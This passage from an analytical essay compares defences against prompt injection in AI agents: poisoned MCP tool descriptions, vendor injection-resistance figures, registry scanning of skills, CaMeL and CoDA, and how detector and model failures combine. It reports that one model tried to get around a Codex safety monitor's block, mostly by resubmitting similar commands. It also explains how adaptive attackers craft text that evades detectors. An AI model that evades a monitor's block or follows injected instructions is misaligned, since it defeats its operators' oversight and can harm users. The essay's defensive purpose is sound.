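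The weights are uncertain. Parameter binding and Unicode each have about 210 runs, which is roughly what one scenario produces across 12 setups and 18 models, so each rate depends on a single attack text. The rates are also averages over models. Claude Fable 5 followed the attacker in only 2 of 465 runs, which leaves almost no data for calculating weights for an agent that runs on it. Testers should therefore publish detection rates by attack class, so that operators can apply weights for their own model.

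### Who should check a description

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that the application should protect against rug pulls, since it can review tool calls. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged and is the wrong place to validate them. They also rejected a second report, about tool inputs that skip a format check, saying that this behaviour is intended.

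Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes Haystack, took a similar view but promised to explain the risk better in its documentation.

These replies are partly reasonable. A library can't determine whether a given tool needs a given file, and the researchers' own description scanner missed more than half of their scenarios. But a framework could pin descriptions without evaluating their content. Trusting every server is also hard to justify when public registries let users install servers written by strangers.

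*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) assigns each attack to the part of the system that can stop it earliest, with a second part as a fallback. The six parts are the model, the application, the client software, the server, the network and the registry. Most of the existing defences it maps are concentrated on tools, with gaps in the application, the network and the registry. The application seems especially important because it has access to the tool list, the user's request and the proposed call before anything irreversible happens.

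### What Anthropic and OpenAI deploy

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to resist injections and add detectors or monitors around them. The published rates usually measure the whole product, so readers can't tell from them how many attacks a detector catches or how often it interrupts legitimate work.

Anthropic protects Claude's Chrome extension with classifiers and interventions triggered by an alarm, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 with these safeguards had an ASR of 1.4%, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful remaining risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 lists injection resistance among the largest gains in its agent tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the browser agent in 129 scenarios.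 With a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 2%.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time and against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time in internal tests. These tests also use GPT-Red, so they may favour a model trained against it, much as a detector does best on attacks from its training sources. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such rates are not the probability of a breach in real use.

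Gray Swan, an outside security company, tests both companies' models with attacks from its public competitions. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Figures published by Anthropic | Figures published by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

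The first column comes from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's card. The columns use different sets of attacks. Anthropic's has 1,130, according to TechFeed, which also says that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart helped develop the benchmark. OpenAI's has 1,810. GPT-5.6 Sol is in both columns and did worse on OpenAI's set, so the gap between Opus 5 and Astra is probably smaller than it looks. Neither result shows what an attacker could do by revising attempts against a particular product.

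OpenAI also uses behaviour monitors. In its coding agent Codex, Auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If that model classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and returns a message telling the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, while Astra never did. A monitor that only returns a message therefore relies partly on the agent's cooperation.

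For Astra's public release, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all use that involves tools, which it says requires significant compute. The monitor wasn't designed specifically for injections, though it might detect some of the actions they cause.

### Google and Microsoft

Google lists adversarial training, model hardening and red-teaming (attacks by its own testers) among its defences for Gemini and Workspace. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes automated attackers that revise their injections based on the agent's responses. One test hides an instruction in an email and counts the attack as successful if the agent discloses private information instead of just summarising the email.

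These tests exposed weak defences in older models. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks against Gemini 2.0's defences raised the attack success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on injections from its automated attackers. This history supports Google's testing method, but it is weak evidence of how well current versions of Gemini resist attacks.

Microsoft combines a text detector, Prompt Shields, with hardened system prompts and spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. PYMNTS notes that Prompt Shields works with Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's security monitoring service, so an alert can reach a company's security staff as well as the application.

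### What a registry does with a flag

When Holzbauer and colleagues studied ClawHub and skills.sh in early 2026, both registries showed users their scanners' verdicts and let them decide whether to install a skill.

ClawHub evidently doesn't remove every skill that a scanner flags. Xiong and Zhang report that 24,148 skills had a flag from at least one of ClawHub's three scanners on 22 June 2026. By 14 July, only 1,601 of the registry's 65,175 skills had disappeared from its public list. Even if all of those had been flagged, more than 22,500 flagged skills were still listed. ClawHub may since have cleared some of them or attached warnings.

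Removing every flagged skill would be a poor policy, because flagged skills made up 39% of those that all three scanners covered, and human reviewers disagreed with many of the flags. ClawHub could instead block skills that a scanner labels malicious until a person has reviewed them, and warn users about those labelled suspicious. This rule would block 210 skills and add warnings to 4,643 if it used VirusTotal's labels, but would block only one and add warnings to 22,862 if it used the language-model scanner's.

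A registry's verdict has a lot of influence because users see little other information about a skill. Almost every ClawHub skill has an automated review status, but only 1.7% have a user comment. On skills.sh, a verdict can go out of date because the site lists skills from outside repositories, whose owners can change the files after a scan.

### Defences that don't recognise attacks

Some defences limit what an agent can do, whether or not anything has recognised an attack. Each still leaves some work for a detector.

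CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted data away from planning by using two models. One receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without seeing any tool output. The other extracts values from tool outputs but can't call tools. Ordinary code then runs the plan and checks where each value came from before allowing a tool call.

When the user asks about rain in New York, the plan is to fetch the forecast, extract the chance of rain and report it. An instruction inside the forecast can't add a step that opens a private file. However, the planning model has to read tool descriptions to write its plan, so a poisoned description still reaches it. Scanning and pinning descriptions would help here and add little work, because the application needs to do it only when a tool is new or has changed. The design doesn't suit a request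 such as "do everything on my to-do list", because the agent can't plan the steps before reading the list.

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, enforce a policy while the model is writing a tool call. Their system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole output and refine it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. At each refinement, CoDA finds the fields that the policy covers, such as a recipient, and rules out forbidden values. It then chooses the permitted probabilities closest to the model's own:

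new probability of a permitted value = its old probability / total old probability of all permitted values.

Suppose an injection raises the probability that the model will send a report to Eve to 0.7, leaving 0.2 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. If the policy permits only Alice and Bob, Eve's probability becomes zero, however persuasive the injection was, and theirs become 0.67 and 0.33. In practice, CoDA works on tokens, and a name may take several.

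With correct policies supplied in advance, CoDA reduced the success of adaptive attacks to zero. The enforcement worked well, but someone has to write the policies. When a language model inferred them from the user's request, greater security meant fewer completed tasks. A policy also can't stop an attack that stays within it, such as one that puts false figures in the report to Alice. A text detector might catch that attack, but it could also raise false alarms on any document the agent reads.

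Least privilege means giving the agent only the tools and data that its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about the weather doesn't need access to private files. This restriction makes assistants less convenient, because users like having one that can do everything. A detector could make the restriction more flexible. For example, after a suspicious output, the application could withdraw the tools that send data and let the agent keep using the others. A false alarm would then be less disruptive than if the application stopped the whole task.

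User confirmation leaves the decision to a person. OpenAI tests its models with a policy that specifies when they should ask the user, for example before some purchases. In deliberately difficult office tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra was already more careful, and its overall rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tasks contained ambiguous requests, not injections. Confirmation might be less effective against an attacker who can influence what the agent tells the user.

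People who see too many approval requests will start approving them without reading. Using a detector to limit requests to suspicious cases can reduce their number, but then users aren't asked about attacks the detector misses. For irreversible actions such as payments, asking every time is safer.

Limits on outgoing traffic make data theft harder even after an injection has worked. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether an agent is about to send conversation data to an outside address. Blockchain News reports that the user sees exactly what would be sent and has to confirm it, or the system blocks the action. This confirmation step shows the user more than the Cursor dialog that hid the stolen key. But limits on outgoing traffic don't help when the attacker wants the agent to delete files or give a false answer, so a detector is more useful in those cases.

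### How much two layers give

Suppose a detector misses 30% of attacks, and the model alone would obey 10%. If the two are independent, 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of attacks succeed. But if the detector misses every attack that the model would obey, 10% succeed, the same as without the detector. The detector could also catch every attack that the model would obey, in which case none succeed.

In general, if the detector misses a share m and the model obeys a share o,

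ASR = m × o + ρ × √(m(1 − m) × o(1 − o)),

where ρ is the correlation between an attack being missed and being obeyed. In the example, a correlation of only 0.2 nearly doubles the ASR, from 3% to almost 6%. A third layer that misses 20% would reduce the 3% to 0.6% if it were independent of the other two, but it might not reduce the 10% at all.

There is little evidence on whether attacks that evade a detector are also more likely to work on the model. For fixed attacks the correlation may be small, since Biswas found no clear difference in success between the attacks that detectors missed and those they caught. An adaptive attacker changes this by searching for text that both gets past the detector and works on the model. In Chen and colleagues' test, nearly all the successful attacks had passed the detector.

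Anthropic published the most useful figures. They come from tests of the Chrome extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The last two columns show the attack success rate (ASR) with safeguards divided by the ASR without them.

| Model | ASR, model alone | ASR, old safeguards | ASR, new safeguards | Successes remaining, old | Successes remaining, new |
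|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 78% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 78% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 93% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 95% | 18% |

The new safeguards reduced successful attacks by more than four fifths on three of the models and by exactly four fifths on Haiku 4.5. The old safeguards did very little for Opus 4.5. With both versions of the safeguards, a larger share of the successes remained on the two models that were harder to attack. This could reflect a positive correlation between fooling a model and evading detection, if attacks good enough to fool a more resistant model are also harder to detect. The results are only weak evidence of this, because the number of attempts differed between the bars of Anthropic's chart and the attacker could adapt to each setup. Calculating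 the correlation would also require the safeguards' miss rate on all attacks, which Anthropic would have to publish.

Safeguards also help less here when attackers can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so a detector could not have improved the result but could have raised false alarms.

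ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the success rate of prompt injection attacks falls to about zero when Opus 5 is combined with injection probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode. That may well be true of the attacks Anthropic tried, but for other attacks it depends on whether the three layers fail independently.

### Useful layer or false assurance

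Detection is useful because it can remove a large share of attacks without changing what the agent can do. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google DeepMind argues for defences at every level of a system because no single defence is reliable against attackers who adapt. Operators also learn from alarms that someone is attacking, which they wouldn't learn from a silent refusal by the model. A small classifier costs little to run, although a more thorough system, such as OpenAI's monitoring, can be expensive.

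Cardei and colleagues argue, by contrast, that tests on fixed attacks give a false sense of security. An operator who has seen a 95% detection rate may connect an agent to a bank account she would otherwise have kept separate. A user may install a skill because the registry marks it as clean. Both would be taking a risk because they trust a detector that can't protect them from it.

Whether safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks depends on how operators respond to the reassurance. The new safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a factor of 5.7. This is a clear improvement if the operator changes nothing else. If she responds by giving the agent ten times as many risky tasks, the expected number of successful attacks rises by about three quarters. An operator can avoid this by deciding what the agent may do as if there were no detector, then adding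 one.
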